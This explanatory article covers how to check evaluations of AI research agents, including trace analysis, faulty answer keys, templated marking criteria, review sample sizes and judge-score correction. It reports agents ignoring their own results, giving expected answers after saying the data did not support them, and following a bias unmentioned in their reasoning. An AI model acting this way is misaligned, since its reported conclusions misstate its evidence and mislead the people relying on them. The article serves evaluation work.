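Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, with tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution and working out a hidden electrical circuit. A language model labelled the steps in each agent's record, or trace, as operations such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of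 traces. Wiemann and colleagues, whose DiscoverPhysics benchmark grades explanations as well as predictions, note that this happened even when agents reached correct answers, so it can't be detected by checking only the answers.

The 68% figure may overstate the problem. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as setting up a molecular simulation, where a result often just confirms that a step succeeded, so there may be nothing to revise. It was lowest, at 60%, in tasks that call for testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested. All three date from 2025 or earlier.

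But newer studies report a similar weakness. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) uses records of agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, that ran experiments to reach a diagnosis. The agents usually found the evidence that would separate the competing explanations but often failed to act on it.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the data behind questions about cells and genes. Harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the right answer, the benchmark still gave Claude agents 77% of its credit. When they reversed the evidence, only 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence, and in 30% the agent kept the original answer and still got credit. Some agents reported that the data didn't support an answer,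 then gave the expected one anyway.

A generator can produce the same question with the evidence missing or reversed, which makes this kind of experiment easy to run without anyone reading a trace. Bentham and Srikumar suggest another automatic check, recording whether a model ever opened the data that a question depends on. Repeating a task also helps expose lucky answers. On two of the chemistry tasks that Ríos-García and colleagues studied, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

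These checks can reveal an unsupported answer but not what went wrong. Bentham and Srikumar therefore examined 100 wrong responses from each of five models by hand and recorded the first mistake in each. All the models had trouble selecting the right files and rows, though the stronger ones made fewer mistakes before that step. This also affects how we should interpret the models' results on unanswerable questions, because a model that has opened the wrong file never checks whether the right one contains an answer.

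Horstmann and colleagues reviewed what agents did after plotting their own results. Agents sometimes spotted a fault and fixed it. But on every task where agents looked at pictures, they more often overlooked the fault, dismissed it as harmless, or had plotted something that couldn't answer their question.

*Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that traces are usually too long for human review, and that models can follow a social bias without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A reviewer can read a sample of shortened traces instead of every trace in full. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* uses logs of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, with a median of 22 experiments, that stop just before the agent commits to a diagnosis. A reviewer could decide what the evidence in such a log supports, then compare that with the agent's conclusion.

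### Is an unexpected response a valid alternative?

When several capable models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. In the fly study, agents kept failing one task on particular videos. Horstmann and colleagues investigated and found that the reference solution had flipped coordinates. Another task exposed a bug in the scientists' code, along with errors in their definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. In the statistical task, the reference code discarded some of the leg movements that extended beyond the stimulation period. The prompt didn't mention this step and agents tended to omit it, so Horstmann and colleagues removed it from the reference.

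Wrong answer keys matter most when models get nearly everything right. In the set of 50 problems from Chandra and colleagues, each wrong key would lower a model's score by two percentage points, the entire gap between GPT-6 Astra's 98% and a perfect score. Experts re-marked responses to physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which reports both broken evaluations and leading models close to the maximum score.

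Once a person has accepted an alternative, a program can often apply that decision to later responses. One prompt in the fly study originally required agents to list the flies' paths in a fixed order, only to make marking easier. Horstmann and colleagues dropped that requirement and had the checker match each path to its counterpart. They also changed how the checker marks significance tests, where an effect usually counts as significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The checker now accepts a response if it reaches the same verdict as the reference or if its p-value is within 10% of the reference value. For example, a response of 0.051 passes when the reference is 0.049, because the values are only 4% apart even though the verdicts differ.

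Knowledge of the subject also helps prevent a checker from accepting wrong answers. Horstmann and colleagues mention a cell-counting task in another benchmark that allows an average error of 30 cells, although some images contain as few as nine. An agent could miss every cell in those images and stay well within the limit.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Human-made tests contain errors as well. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* cites published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The paper also introduces FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks. In the paper's human audit, experts solved each problem themselves before comparing their answer with the key. This is a good safeguard because someone who reads the key first may accept a plausible but faulty solution.

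A second reviewer who works independently can catch more faulty questions and help estimate roughly how many remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 faulty questions, another finds 8, and 4 were found by both. The second reviewer caught 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If that is the second reviewer's usual rate, their 8 are 40% of the total, so there are about 20. Together, the reviewers have found 14, which leaves about 6. The true number is probably higher, because subtle faults tend to escape both reviewers. Planting a few known faults in the sample is another way to measure how many a reviewer misses.

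Reviewers can also distort a score by looking only at rejected responses. Every correction then raises the score, while wrong responses that the checker accepted go unnoticed. It's better to review some accepted responses too and to hide which model wrote each one.

### Criteria with blanks

A long scientific analysis needs many marking criteria, and the right values change with every seed. PARAMETR-Bench, the framework from the experiment with public and private seeds, handles this with metarubrics, which are criteria with blanks. The process has three steps:

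1. An expert writes a criterion such as "Did the model find that galaxy [name] has a redshift of [value], or a value between [lower limit] and [upper limit]?" and gives it a weight and a category.
2. The generator fills the blanks from the same data that it used to make the question, and produces one criterion for each galaxy. One galaxy might have a redshift of 0.02978, with limits of 0.02928 and 0.03028.
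3. A judge model reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. A program then combines the marks into a weighted score.

With a metarubric and a judge model, the expert doesn't have to rewrite the criteria for every instance, and people don't have to mark about 1,900 criteria in each run. Each criterion contains the right value, so the judge only has to find a number and compare it, which judge models do much better than deciding whether an answer is plausible. The weight applies to the metarubric as a whole, so redshifts don't count for more in a dataset with more galaxies.

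An expert still has to decide which steps matter, how much each is worth and how wide the limits should be. Someone also has to check the generator, because a bug in it will appear in every criterion it fills in.

Models may also take an approach that the expert didn't foresee. In one task, the model is supposed to read a particle detector's geometry from a picture. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the picture and worked out the geometry from the data. The physicist who designed the task hadn't thought of this approach but accepted it as valid, because the task states a simplification that makes it possible. If a criterion in the image-reading category checked only the resulting numbers, the model's total score would be fair, but its image-reading score would include credit for an image it never opened.

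### Dividing the work

People should review what the generator reuses, and programs should handle the repetition. In practice, an evaluator could proceed like this:

1. **Review every template.** A subject expert and someone from outside the field read the wording, the code and the marking rules. The expert can spot bad science, and the outsider is more likely to notice a convention that specialists take for granted.
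2. **Try the edge cases.** The reviewers look at instances with the smallest and largest values, nearly equal masses, answers close to zero and anything else that might break the formula.
3. **Solve a random sample.** They solve finished instances without seeing the key, because some faults appear only when the wording, numbers and answer come together.
4. **Examine disagreements.** They look at cases where two checkers give different verdicts, or where several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.
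5. **Sample the rest.** They also read some responses on which everything agrees, since the key, the checker and the models may share a mistake.

The FLAME audit combined steps 3 and 4. Experts examined a random 10% of the questions and a second sample of questions that at least one of two strong models had answered differently from the answer key. A strong model is likely to choose the right answer even when the key is wrong, so the second sample should contain more faulty questions, and its fault rate is a poor estimate of the rate for the whole test. The two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had also written and checked the questions, so this search would have missed any mistake they shared.

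### How many instances to check

Suppose reviewers check 60 randomly chosen instances and find no faults. If a share p of all instances were faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So with 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of the instances are faulty. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number checked. The limits for other results and sample sizes follow from the same reasoning, and the last column assumes 24 minutes per instance, the average in the FLAME audit:

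| Instances checked | Faults found | Upper limit on faulty share | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 24 hours |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 24 hours |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 120 hours |

FLAME's experts found errors in 3% of the random machine-learning questions and in none of the random finance questions. The finance review took 60 hours, enough for about 150 questions, including some from a separate sample of questions that models had answered incorrectly. The random finance sample was therefore too small to rule out a 2% error rate.

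The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only 80% of faults and find none in 60 instances, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 4.9% to about 6% (4.9% / 0.8).

The 5% limit also applies to the test as a whole, not to each template. A sample of 60 instances from Reasoning Gym, which has 105 tasks, would miss at least 45 of them. Five of the missed tasks could be completely broken without exceeding the limit, and anyone who used only one of those five would get only faulty questions. Reviewers should therefore read every template before sampling.

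### Correcting automatic scores with a human sample

People can also use a small sample to correct a score that a judge model has computed from thousands of responses. The method is called prediction-powered inference, because it combines many cheap predictions, here the judge's marks, with a few trusted labels. The corrected score is

average of the judge's marks on the large set + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

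where each mark is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The second term estimates how far the judge's average is off.

Suppose a judge marks 10,000 responses from one model and accepts 78% of them. Human reviewers and the judge then both mark another 200 randomly chosen responses. The judge accepts 160, but the reviewers find that 16 of these are wrong and that 4 of the rejected responses are right, so 148 are correct. On this sample, the judge's score is 80% and the reviewers' is 74%, so subtracting 6 percentage points from the original 78% gives a corrected score of 72%.

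The corrected score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, compared with about 6.1 points for the human figure of 74% alone. Without the judge, people would have to mark nearly 390 responses to get the same precision. The corrected score is more precise because the judge and the reviewers agree on 90% of the sample, so the difference between their marks varies less than the marks themselves do.

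A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge were wrong on 40% of responses, with equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, the margin would grow to about 8.8 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the human marks alone. One version of the method gives the judge's marks less weight when they are unreliable.

The human sample has to be random, so it can't be drawn from the disputed cases in step 4. It should also cover many templates, since responses to the same template tend to share mistakes. Each model needs its own sample because a judge may be more lenient with one model than another. In the solar-cell study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient with the best system when grading without the answers. A single correction based on all six systems would have left that system's score too high.
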